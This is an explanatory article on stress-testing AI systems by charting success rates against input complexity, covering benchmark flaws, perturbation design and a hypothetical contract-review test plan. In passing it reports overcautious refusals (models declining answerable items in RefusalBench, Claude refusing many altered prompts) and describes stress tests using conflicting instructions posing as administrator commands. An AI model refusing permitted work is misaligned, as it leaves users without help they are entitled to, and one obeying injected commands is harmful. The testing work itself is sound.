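# Stress-testing AI systems: charting performance against input complexity and setting limits on use

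## What a single benchmark score hides and a performance curve shows

Stress-testing an AI system means making its inputs harder in known steps and recording how often the system still succeeds at each step. It extends a simpler and far more common test, the benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A benchmark may consist of school mathematics problems, medical exam questions or faulty computer programs to repair. Testers can give the same benchmark to any number of systems, and the usual result for each is one number, the percentage of items it got right. AI companies print these percentages in their launch announcements, and customers act on them. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs, which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a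 model.

A benchmark's percentage score is an average, so it depends on the mix of easy and hard items in the set. Whoever assembled the benchmark fixed that mix, often without meaning to. A performance curve separates the results by one property of the input. The tester picks the property (the factor), such as document length, collects test items at several settings of it (the levels), and plots the success rate at each level.

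### The same assistant in two departments

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a company's lawyers review contracts using an assistant that runs on a language model. It reads a contract and answers a question about it, such as how many days' notice a supplier must give before ending the agreement. Its testers ran 200 tests in each of five length bands and checked each answer against a lawyer's.

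| Contract length (invented figures) | Errors in 200 tests | Error rate | Success rate | Share of purchasing's contracts | Share of lending's contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 pages | 4 | 2% | 98% | 40% | 5% |
| 11–25 pages | 6 | 3% | 97% | 30% | 10% |
| 26–50 pages | 14 | 7% | 93% | 20% | 25% |
| 51–100 pages | 30 | 15% | 85% | 8% | 30% |
| 101–200 pages | 52 | 26% | 74% | 2% | 30% |

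The success rates plotted against length form the performance curve. It is nearly flat up to 25 pages, after which the error rate roughly doubles from one band to the next. With 200 tests per band, the true rates could be a few points higher or lower. The last two columns show the traffic mixes of two departments, meaning the share of each department's contracts in each band. Purchasing handles mostly short supply agreements, and lending handles mostly long loan contracts.

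To get the score that a department would see, multiply each success rate by that band's share of the traffic and add up the results:

- Purchasing: 0.40 × 98 + 0.30 × 97 + 0.20 × 93 + 0.08 × 85 + 0.02 × 74 = 95.2%
- Lending: 0.05 × 98 + 0.10 × 97 + 0.25 × 93 + 0.30 × 85 + 0.30 × 74 = 85.6%

The assistant is the same in both lines. In a thousand contracts, purchasing would get about 48 wrong answers and lending about 145. If a seller advertised "95% accurate" based on purchasing's contracts, the claim would be false for lending. Pooling all 1,000 tests gives 89.4%, which fits neither department because the testers chose to run the same number of tests in every band.

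An average score generally carries over to a new setting only if the mix of contract lengths does too, although a system with a flat curve scores the same under any mix, and two different mixes can happen to produce the same average. The 85.6% figure also depends on a 60-page loan contract being as hard for the assistant as the 60-page contracts in the test. If loan contracts rely more on cross-references or on definitions in other documents, the assistant may score lower on them at every length, and reweighting the test results by length will not reveal this.

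An average score gives the least warning about rare inputs. Contracts of more than 100 pages make up 2% of purchasing's traffic, so they can change its score by at most two points. If the assistant had answered wrongly on every one of them, purchasing's score would have been 93.7% instead of 95.2%. Few buyers would infer from that difference that the assistant fails completely on long documents.

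### Equal averages, different curves

A second invented assistant has an error rate of 4.8% at every length. Both assistants score 95.2% in purchasing, but the equal scores don't show how differently they perform elsewhere. In lending, the first drops to 85.6% while the second stays at 95.2%. The first is still the better tool for contracts of up to 25 pages, where it makes errors in only 2% or 3% of cases.

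SWE-bench Verified, for a long time the standard test of AI programming, consists of 500 tasks from twelve open-source software projects. The system receives a project's code and a report of a fault, and writes a correction. It passes if the corrected code passes a set of automatic tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* came with annotators' estimates of how long each task would take an experienced engineer, which can be used to sort the tasks by difficulty. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that annotators put 39% of the tasks at under 15 minutes, 52% at between 15 minutes and an hour, 8% at one to four hours, and only three tasks at longer than that. Nearly half of all tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. The headline score therefore mainly measures how well a system makes small repairs in a few well-known projects.

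Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives results by difficulty for 88 systems. Here are three of them, with a last column that recomputes the score as if the three main bands counted equally:

| Model | Published score | Under 15 min (194 tasks) | 15 min to 1 hour (261 tasks) | 1 to 4 hours (42 tasks) | Score with three equal bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 80.8% | 87% | 80% | 57% | 74.7% |
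| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.6% | 84% | 77% | 76% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 79.6% | 87% | 79% | 50% | 72.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash have the same published score, to the decimal. But on tasks of one to four hours, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 32 of 42 and Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 21. For a team with as many long repairs as short ones, the two models' scores would differ by seven points. These figures show how a single score can hide a difference, but they are weak evidence about which model is better, because 42 tasks is a small sample and the benchmark has serious faults.

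### Faults that a curve does not repair

Those faults led OpenAI to give up the benchmark. It explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February 2026, eighteen months after the benchmark's launch. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. They found serious defects in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests failed correct solutions because they required a particular function name that the task never mentioned, and others because they checked for repairs that the task description left out.

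OpenAI also found leakage, meaning that test items had appeared in the models' training data. Every leading model it examined could reproduce the original human-written fix, or specific details of the task text, for at least some tasks. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter that the task description does not clearly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a recollection that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

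Defective tasks lower the score, and leakage raises it. The audit found about 82 defective tasks, a sixth of the benchmark. If a system that had never seen those tasks could solve none of them, it could score at most about 84%. The top entry in Vals AI's table had reached 97.0% by 1 September 2026. Better guessing at unstated requirements may explain part of the gap, but leakage probably contributes too.

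Another problem at 97% is that the benchmark is saturated, meaning all the strong systems get nearly everything right, so the differences between their scores carry little information. Seven systems in the table score 95% or more, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. The same happened to older benchmarks such as MNIST, a test of machine learning methods that once had an active leaderboard. Current methods reach about 99.87% on it, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), and researchers regard it as solved.

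Even when the tasks are sound, a benchmark score depends on what counts as success and what exactly is being tested. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of projects from the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written corrections as they would review a colleague's. They would have rejected many that pass the automatic tests. They also accepted only 68% of 47 human-written corrections that the projects had already adopted, and METR uses that rate as its baseline for comparison. The software around the model also affects the score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, now labelled "Flawed", records that scores rose significantly when the research group upgraded its tools, test environments and usage limits in February 2026.

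OpenAI first responded by recommending a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated check with human supervision flagged 200 tasks as broken, and a panel of engineers identified 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation five months after making it.

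Leaked tasks and bad answer keys are separate problems from the mix of tasks and need separate remedies. Fresh unpublished tasks guard against leakage, and audits catch bad answer keys. Even with both problems fixed, a benchmark score would still be an average over that benchmark's own mix of tasks. Plotting a curve does not correct bad items either. Leaked tasks inflate the success rate at whatever level of complexity they fall, and if defective tasks cluster among the hard ones, they make a system's decline look steeper than it is.

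Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. Ganhotra worries that some of the 70% may come from leaked or badly marked tasks. Even if every task were sound, the director would have another reason to hesitate, because about nine-tenths of the benchmark's tasks are repairs that take under an hour, and the team's own backlog is unlikely to have that mix.

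### Early alternatives to the single number

Researchers were looking for ways around the single number before today's language models came into wide use. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, objected that one aggregate figure makes it hard to work out where a model fails and how to fix it. Their alternative, CheckList, borrows from software engineering. The tester draws up a grid with abilities as rows, such as handling negation or names, and three types of test as columns:

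- A minimum functionality test uses many simple sentences that target one ability.
- An invariance test changes something that should not affect the answer, such as a place name.
- A directional test makes a change whose effect on the answer is known, such as adding an insult to a complaint, which should not make the verdict more favourable.

The grid exposed failures hidden by good average scores. Google's commercial service for judging whether a text is positive or negative failed 76.4% of a set of simple negated sentences, and its answer changed in 20.8% of cases when testers swapped one location for another. A research model with 94.8% accuracy on a standard benchmark failed 54.8% of the items in which a writer asks a question, such as whether a pilot was fantastic, and answers "No". In a user study, practitioners with CheckList found almost three times as many faults as those without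 it.

Two years later, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) widened the set of things to measure. HELM ran 30 language models on 16 core scenarios, each a combination of task, subject area and language. It applied seven kinds of measurement: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its success rate), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. HELM covered 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and measurement. It also gave all the models the same tests under the same conditions. Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common.

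HELM measured robustness as worst-case accuracy across a set of small changes to the input, such as typing errors. The most accurate models were usually also the most robust, but some models' accuracy fell sharply. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, had the third-best accuracy on a question-answering test, at 72.6%, but its worst-case accuracy was 38.9%.

CheckList breaks the average down by type of failure, and HELM breaks it down by scenario and measure of quality. Both compare altered inputs with unaltered ones, but neither was originally designed to raise the difficulty in steps. HELM's two scores for TNLG v2, 72.6% and 38.9%, are in effect the two ends of a curve. A user whose documents contain some errors, but fewer than the worst case, cannot tell from these scores where in that range to expect the model's performance.

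### What single scores are good for

Single scores have advantages, most plainly their lower cost. HELM's full programme took 4,939 runs and 17.4 million queries, with $38,001 in fees to commercial providers and about 19,500 hours of graphics-processor time. Curves also require many tests. The invented assistant needed 1,000 tests for one factor at five levels, and testing every combination of three such factors, with 200 tests for each combination, would take 25,000. A single score also allows products to be compared, because they are all tested on the same items. A company can learn a good deal about its own work from a curve based on its confidential contracts, but outsiders can't compare another product against that curve without access to the same contracts.

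The most interesting defence of benchmarks is that they rank models. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the order in which they place models, not the scores themselves. He thinks benchmarks got this right, but he is also critical of them. In the introduction to a Quanta Magazine interview, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning".

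His evidence comes from image recognition and is presented in an essay with the same title as the book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems). Through the 2010s, researchers competed on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Models that did better on ImageNet also did better on many other collections, but their accuracy varied, even between similar collections. Researchers then built ImageNot, a set of noisy pictures from the web that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

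*SHELF* (2026) ranks 24 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare them, by how well they handle the subjects of texts. The models rank in almost the same order on two natural collections, with a correlation of 0.958, where 1 means identical rankings. The ranking on SHELF's own artificial collection is similar to both, but less closely matched.

Hardt qualifies the claim for language models. Developers train these models on much of the internet, so one model's training data may include far more material resembling the test than another's. Hardt compares the model with more of this material to a weaker student who crammed harder for the exam. In benchmarks that merge many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can also change the order at the top. He writes that these benchmarks lack the stability of the ImageNet years.

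Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Without extra training, the models ranked differently from benchmark to benchmark, even when the benchmarks targeted similar skills. The rankings became consistent when every model received the same extra training for a benchmark before being tested on it. This method helps researchers compare models' potential, but it is less useful to a customer who will use the product as sold.

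Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found more agreement among untreated models, but only for some subjects. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of ability, such as reasoning and knowledge, agreed consistently, and reasoning tests often agreed with knowledge tests as well as with each other. Rankings on safety tests often agreed weakly or not at all. The result on ability is compatible with the contradictions that Zhang and colleagues report. The open models in the study range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and across such a wide range two tests can agree on the broad order but disagree about models ranked close together, which are usually the ones a buyer is choosing between.

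The mix of easy and hard inputs can also change the order of closely ranked systems. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.7 Flash scores 80.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 scores 79.6%, but when the three main difficulty bands are weighted equally, Gemini scores 74.7% and Claude scores 79.0%. This happens when the two systems' performance curves cross. If one system is better at every difficulty level, it scores higher under every mix, and a single score is enough to identify it.

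Even a perfectly reliable ranking doesn't show whether a system is accurate enough for a given use. The invented assistant could be the best on the market and still go wrong on 26% of contracts over 100 pages. Whether a person should check its answers on those contracts depends on that error rate. In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on real requests from scientists, three AI judges put 1,602 runs in nearly the same order, with an agreement of 0.955 on a scale that ends at 1. But they disagreed on how many of the nine models reached a mark of 8. Two models did by the scores of two judges, and none did by the scores of the third.

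## Choosing what to vary and building the test inputs

To draw a performance curve, a tester needs inputs that get harder in one known respect and stay the same in all others. Real documents rarely come that way. In the invented company, most of the very long contracts are loan agreements and most of the short ones are supply agreements, so a curve drawn from contracts as they arrive would mix the effect of length with the effect of contract type. Testers therefore usually build their inputs. They take real items with known answers, called seeds, and make altered versions of each one. The work has five steps:

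1. List the properties of real inputs that might affect the result, and choose a few of them as factors.
2. Fix the levels of each factor, starting from the unaltered baseline.
3. Make a version of every seed at every level.
4. Measure how large each alteration turned out to be.
5. Check that the correct answer is still the one the tester assumes.

### Finding factors and setting levels

The best sources of factors to test are the system's real inputs and its past failures. A property is worth testing if it varies in use and could plausibly change the result. The invented company's contracts are all in English, so its testers can ignore language. They can also ignore file names, which vary a lot, because there is no reason to think they affect the result.

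*Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) offers a longer checklist for defence testers. O'Brien, a former US Army evaluator, published it in the journal of the International Test and Evaluation Association (ITEA). She advises starting from a diagram of the whole system, because every component and connection can be a source of factors to vary. Her example is a system that searches a fixed collection of documents and passes what it finds to a language model. Users differ in experience and available time, and their questions may contain jargon, typing errors or a false assumption. Documents may be poor scans or have footnotes that interrupt the text, and the collection may hold obsolete versions or nothing on the topic. She also lists properties of the answer, such as whether it sits on one page or has to be pieced together from several documents.

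Testers cannot set all of these conditions, but they can record them. O'Brien suggests tagging each result with the conditions that applied. A company that already has a few hundred checked answers can tag those first, see which conditions occur with errors, and then build controlled tests for the ones most likely to cause them.

The levels should cover the range that occurs in use. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), which tests driver-assistance software on distorted camera images, has a sensible rule for setting the top level. Three assessors independently increased each distortion until a person could no longer tell how to drive from the picture. The developers put the top level just below that point and divided the range into five equal steps. For contracts, the equivalent limit is a scan that a lawyer can no longer read.

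A level mild enough that it should make no difference is also useful. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models decline to answer when the source material is defective, using three levels of defect. At the lowest level, a competent reader can still work out the answer, so a model that declines is being too cautious.

### Using the same seeds at every level

If the 10-page and 100-page tests use different questions, the 100-page questions may be harder, in which case performance will fall even if length has no effect. Testers can remove this difference by asking the same 200 questions at both lengths. They can then also pick out the questions that the system got right at 10 pages and wrong at 100, and read those answers to find the cause.

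Sharing seeds does not help if the alteration also changes something else. The makers of GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test set, took 100 school maths problems and wrote 50 new versions of each by swapping names and numbers. They found that 25 models did worse on the new versions and concluded that the models were not really reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the models and noticed that the new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change, and in four of those the change was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for the size of the numbers.

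Some testers screen the seeds first. Muhamed and colleagues built one of their two test sets from questions that all the leading models in their study had answered correctly, so that a later failure would point to the alteration. The baseline then needs a fresh run, because a model that got a question right once may get it wrong on a second attempt. If the selection run is also used as the baseline, this ordinary inconsistency will look like harm caused by the alteration.

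### Measuring severity on the finished input

Testers often have a language model write the altered versions, but a model told to reword a problem heavily may return a light edit. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) therefore labels each test by the change it actually contains, so a test requested at level 3 but measured at level 2 counts as level 2.

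Golsefid's study is a good model because it follows all five steps. It starts from the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic, keeps their original numbers, and applies seven kinds of change at five levels. Six kinds don't change the correct answer: rewording, typing errors, layout changes, irrelevant sentences, extra background material, and added instructions that conflict with the task. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the right response is to flag it.

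For the first five kinds, the level depends on how much of the text changed:

change = 1 − 2*M* / *T*

*M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the combined length of the two texts. If a tester adds 200 characters of irrelevant text to a 200-character problem, *M* is 200, *T* is 600, and the change is 0.33. Golsefid grades conflicting instructions by their strongest wording, from a mild "perhaps" to a command supposedly from an administrator. The five levels of unanswerable problems are different defects, such as a missing quantity or an impossible premise.

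Level 3 of one kind of change differs in severity from level 3 of another, because each kind has its own cut-offs. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) measured a similar distance between each of about 11,150 altered questions and its original. It averaged 0.08 for layout changes, 0.26 for synonyms, 0.48 for rewording and 0.49 for an added irrelevant sentence. To compare kinds of change, they matched tests with similar distances. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, instead sets severity by recipe. Light means synonyms, medium adds reordering and distracting text, and heavy adds paraphrase. This method is simpler to build, but the same recipe can change two inputs by quite different amounts.

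The amount of changed text is also a poor guide to how much a change matters. Deleting the line that defines "Business Day" barely alters a 100-page contract, yet it may make a question about deadlines unanswerable. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) had an annotator rate 192 changes by how strongly each should affect the answer. Two automatic measures of textual difference had almost no relation to the ratings, with correlations between −0.28 and 0.07. A language model given the question and the rating criteria reached a correlation of about 0.89. On existing test sets, that model rated more than half of the changes as weak. The study did not test Golsefid's character count, but that measure also ignores the question. For a contract, it is better to measure the factor itself, in pages or missing definitions,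 and to note separately whether the change affects anything the answer depends on.

### Checking that the answer still holds

A change meant to preserve the answer needs a different validity check from a change meant to remove it. *TrustDABench* (2026), a test of data analysis, checks that the task still has the same single answer after the first kind of change, and that the material no longer supports any single answer after the second.

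Golsefid's pipeline makes the same distinction. An automatic check confirms that a problem's quantities are intact. For most kinds of change, a language model then checks that the altered text still implies the original, and a model acting as judge confirms that the added material is irrelevant or that the problem has become unanswerable. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 (79%) passed.

Language models did much of this checking, and the evidence on how far to trust them is mixed. Muhamed and colleagues had four models write altered items and check both their own and one another's. On one of the two test sets, the models passed 91.0% of their own items and 82.1% of the others'. Agreement between checkers was as low as 0.061, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers kept only items that all four models approved, but a human expert who reviewed 180 from each test set still rejected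 7% of one sample and 12% of the other. Results were better in *FaithformBench* (2026), where people agreed with the model judge on 95.9% of 219 items. But those items were altered by planting an error in a step of a mathematical solution, which is easier to confirm than an ambiguity or a missing fact.

Bad items do the most harm when they cluster at the high levels. If 12% of the items at the top level have the wrong answer on file, a perfect system will score about 88% there, and its curve will dip. Such clustering is likely. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) reports a manual check of 381 tasks sampled from 38,692 altered programming tasks. Most changes kept the meaning, but the more aggressive methods sometimes shifted it.

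A strict filter can distort the curve in the other direction. In *DecisionRobust* (2026), two outside models answer most altered items without seeing the reference answer, and an item is kept only if both get it right. This removes broken items, but also sound ones that were too hard for the two models, so the remaining set is easier than it should be. *DecisionRobust* then favours items that several other models get wrong, which helps find weaknesses but makes it hard to estimate how common they are. People make the final decision on every altered text, and they should also check a sample of the rejected items at each level.

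Rejections also leave some seeds with no test at some levels. Golsefid's 100 seeds and five levels give 500 combinations for unanswerable problems, but only 389 such tests passed, so at least 111 combinations have none. The safest way to compare two levels is to use only the seeds that have passing tests at both.

### Accuracy, stability and collapse point

Golsefid ran the tests on four models: o4-mini and gpt-4o-mini from OpenAI, gemini-2.5-flash from Google, and phi4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. Each model also answered the 100 unaltered problems three times to set its baseline.

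The study summarises the results with three measures. *Accuracy* at a level is the average score of the tests there. *Stability* is an average that gives more weight to larger changes:

stability = Σ (score × change) / Σ change

If a model passes a test with a change of 0.1 and fails one with a change of 0.5, its accuracy is 50% but its stability is 0.1 / 0.6, or 17%. The *collapse point* is the first level at which accuracy drops below 80% of the model's baseline.

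The table gives stability for each kind of change, with the collapse point in brackets where there is one.

| Kind of change | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline accuracy) | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |
| Rewording | 97% | 92% | 87% | 69% |
| Typing errors | 99% | 94% | 85% | 47% (level 2) |
| Layout | 99% | 95% | 81% | 73% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 97% | 95% | 68% (level 1) | 73% |
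| Extra background material | 99% | 93% | 65% (level 3) | 78% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87% (level 5) | 74% (level 5) | 69% (level 2) | 56% (level 4) |
| Unanswerable problems | 70% (level 3) | 66% (level 3) | 71% (level 3) | 77% (level 5) |

Gemini-2.5-flash and gpt-4o-mini are five points apart on unaltered problems and 29 points apart when the problems include extra background material. The small phi4-mini performs well with added text but badly with typing errors. A buyer who knew only the baseline scores could not have predicted either result.

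The results for unanswerable problems vary even more with the type of defect. All four models flagged missing information in 92% to 95% of cases and flagged fabricated evidence in 78% to 90%. They did worse on values that nobody can know yet (36% to 74%) and on invented entities (33% to 67%). When a problem rested on an impossible premise, three of the models flagged it only 7% or 8% of the time, and in most other cases they calculated a number. Phi4-mini, the weakest of the four at the maths, flagged 47% of these problems.

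The prompt included a request for a final number, which may have discouraged flagging. But the same models flagged missing information almost every time, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

### How far to trust these results

Golsefid's overall curve, which pools all seven kinds of change, falls steeply at level 5, where o4-mini scores 65%, gemini-2.5-flash 46%, and the other two models 41%. Golsefid attributes the fall to the impossible premises, which are all at level 5 because of how the study numbers its five defects. An impossible premise differs from a missing quantity in kind rather than severity, so the drop doesn't show that performance collapses once inputs become severe enough.

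Impossible premises can't account for the whole drop either. All four models took the same tests, and o4-mini averaged 65% at level 5 while failing nearly all the impossible premises, so these made up at most about 38% of the tests there. Gemini-2.5-flash therefore got at most about 70% of the *other* level 5 tests right, against a baseline of 94%. The explanation fails altogether for phi4-mini, which did better on impossible premises (47%) than on level 5 as a whole (41%). Conflicting instructions, which made every model collapse at level 5 or earlier, are probably another large part of the cause. Separate curves for each kind of change would have shown these effects, which the pooled curve hides.

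The collapse point is useful for comparing how models decline, but it can't serve as a deployment limit because it depends on each model's baseline. With a baseline of 72% on unaltered problems, phi4-mini can fall to 58% without counting as collapsed, while o4-mini counts as collapsed at 78%, which is above phi4-mini's baseline. A company deciding whether to use a system needs a minimum success rate based on how much harm errors would cause.

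There are other reasons for caution about Golsefid's results. The seeds come from a collection published in 2021, so the models may have seen the originals in training, in which case part of the fall from baseline comes from losing the familiar wording. For the unanswerable problems, gpt-4o-mini scored all the responses, including its own. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the method should stay useful longer than the results. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 fixed text changes to competition maths problems and found the leading models largely resilient, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts.

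### Factors that do more harm together

Golsefid varied one thing at a time. That keeps the cause of each drop clear, but real inputs are often difficult in several ways at once. Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026) also tested combinations in *MedDialBench*. Five leading models, acting as doctors, each questioned a patient simulated by another model and then gave a diagnosis. The researchers varied five aspects of the patient's behaviour, each with a milder and a stronger form. Adding a cooperative baseline and six pairs of strong behaviours made 17 configurations, which gave 7,225 dialogues across 85 cases and five models.

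The cooperative patient gave an average accuracy of 78.8%. The table shows the average for each behaviour on its own.

| Patient's behaviour | Milder form | Stronger form |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear speech | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| Misunderstanding the illness | 73.0% | 68.5% |
| Contradicting or inventing facts | 75.8% | 56.5% |
| Holding back information | 76.0% | 68.9% |
| Difficult attitude | 72.2% | 70.6% |

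Grading the behaviours by severity showed that performance declined in different patterns. An occasional contradiction lowered performance by only 3 points, but outright invention lowered it by 22. A tester who tried only the milder form would have classed contradictions as a minor problem.

To find out whether two behaviours interact, Luo and colleagues worked out what accuracy to expect if they did not:

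expected accuracy = (accuracy with A × accuracy with B) / baseline accuracy

DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy was 74.1% at baseline, 54.1% with invented facts, and 72.9% with incoherent speech. The expected accuracy with both together is 54.1 × 72.9 / 74.1, or 53.2%, but the observed accuracy was 28.2%, just over half of that. Across the five models, accuracy with this pair averaged 70% of the expected figure. Incoherent speech had looked harmless by itself, so a tester varying one factor at a time would probably have dropped it from the plan.

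Accuracy was 70% to 81% of the predicted level for all three pairs that included invented facts, and close to the prediction for the three pairs without them. In one case, the patient had a harmless form of vertigo set off by moving the head. All five models diagnosed it correctly when the patient only invented facts and when the patient only withheld facts. When the patient did both, four of the five diagnosed a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. The patient had hidden how short the attacks were and what triggered them, and had given invented details instead.

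Luo and colleagues also counted the cases that a model diagnosed correctly at baseline and under each behaviour separately. When the behaviours were combined, 35% to 44% of these cases failed if the pair included invented facts, compared with 11% to 16% for the other pairs. The lower range gives a rough idea of how many would fail anyway, and the difference is large enough to take seriously even with only 85 cases. They also had a model check whether the patient had followed its script in 100 dialogues. The required behaviour appeared in 94.3% of the dialogues that called for one, and no unwanted behaviour appeared. But they tested only six of the ten possible pairs, and only in their strongest forms, so the results provide little evidence about mild difficulties that coincide.

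### When there are too many combinations to run

Three factors with six levels each make 216 combinations, and a fourth raises the number to 1,296. O'Brien warns that even a simple system soon has more factors than anyone can test. She advises choosing factors based on the conditions the system will face, what the people relying on it need to know, and the resources available. There are also several ways to reduce the amount of testing.

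One approach, combinatorial interaction testing, comes from software testing and looks for failures that arise when settings interact. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) describes it as well established and recently extended to language models. The tester picks a small set of combinations in which every pair of settings occurs at least once. For three factors with six levels each, 36 combinations are enough. This finds failures efficiently, but because each pair appears only once, it gives little information about how often they occur.

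A fractional factorial design is better for estimating effects. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used one to study five changes to the design of small language models, running a balanced 16 of the 32 possible combinations. The drawback is aliasing, which means that a tester cannot separate certain effects using only the selected runs. For example, a tester studying length, wording and missing definitions as on-off factors might run four of the eight combinations: each factor alone, and all three together. The tester then cannot distinguish the effect of wording from an interaction between length and missing definitions. Such designs suit a first screening of many candidate factors. *TCARD* (2026) uses a related method to choose prompt components, where one component can cancel another.

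The third option is to run the simple combinations and predict the rest. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, ran every test with one or two factors and trained a small statistical model to predict those with three or four. In the 216-combination case, this meant running 91 tests, including the baseline, and predicting the other 125. The error in the aggregate estimates stayed below 7%, with 60% to 80% less computation. The method was tested on four image tasks and one language task, all using small specialised models, so the results may not carry over to contract review. However, it does run all the two-factor tests, and *MedDialBench* found its interactions between pairs of factors.

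Arif and colleagues also describe a shortcut for factors that act independently, where the success rates are multiplied, so 90% and 80% give 72%. This works only if the system is nearly perfect at baseline. If the baseline is 80% and neither factor has any effect, multiplying gives 64%, but the true figure is still 80%. The formula in *MedDialBench* avoids this error by dividing by the baseline.

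### A test plan for the contract assistant

The invented company's testers choose to vary length, missing definitions and the wording of the question. They record scan quality as a tag. They use 200 questions as seeds, half from purchasing and half from lending, with answers checked by a lawyer. Each question comes with a contract of at most 10 pages. Few loan contracts are that short, so a lawyer cuts them down to the parts needed to answer the question.

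| Factor (invented plan) | Baseline | Altered levels | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | up to 10 pages | 25, 50, 100 and 200 pages | 800 |
| Missing definitions | none | one the question doesn't need; one it needs; two it needs | 600 |
| Wording | full question from a lawyer | a few keywords; typing errors; a rambling email | 600 |

With 200 baseline tests, the single-factor part comes to 2,200 tests. The three wordings have no natural order, so the testers will compare them without drawing a curve. Removing a definition that the question doesn't need shouldn't change the assistant's response, so doing this will show whether the assistant flags problems too readily.

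The testers then choose one altered level of each factor: 100 pages, one needed definition missing, and keywords. They test these levels in each of the three pairs and all together, which adds 800 tests. Together with the baseline and the single-factor tests, these cover all eight on-off combinations, so aliasing isn't a problem. The total is 3,000 tests, compared with 16,000 for all 80 combinations of levels.

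For 100 pages with keywords, they can compare the result with the formula from *MedDialBench*. They can't do that when a needed definition is missing, because success then means flagging the gap instead of giving the answer. In that case, they will directly compare the flagging rates at 10 and 100 pages.

Before running any tests, they count the pages of each finished document and use a program to confirm that the clauses containing the answer are unchanged. A lawyer reads every contract with a definition removed to make sure no other clause supplies the meaning. The lawyer has to check the 100-page versions again, because the material added to lengthen a contract may define the missing term.

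## Testing longer and longer documents

When testers lengthen a contract, the added text may also introduce a second plausible answer, move the relevant clause to a place where the system reads less reliably, or give the system more to count. A test of length has to separate these effects from the effect of length itself.

Language models process text in tokens, which in English average about three quarters of a word. Developers advertise each model's context window, the largest number of tokens it accepts at once. A 200-page contract at 500 words a page is about 133,000 tokens, and several current models accept a million. But a model can accept a document and still answer questions about it badly. A buyer therefore needs to know the usable length, the longest input at which the system still succeeds often enough for the job.

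### Lengthening a document without making the question harder

To test length alone, a tester takes a question and the passage that answers it, leaves both unchanged, and adds padding until the document is long enough. The padding can be of several kinds:

- Unrelated text, such as essays inserted into a contract, is easy to find and unlikely to contain a second answer. However, the clause that matters then stands out more than it would in a real contract.
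- Related text that doesn't answer the question provides distractors. If the question is how much notice the supplier must give, the customer's notice period is a distractor. Distractors make the test more realistic, but the tester has to check that none of them is also a correct answer.
- Blank space, such as thousands of space characters, contains nothing to misread. No real contract looks like this, but if performance still falls, misleading content can't be the reason.

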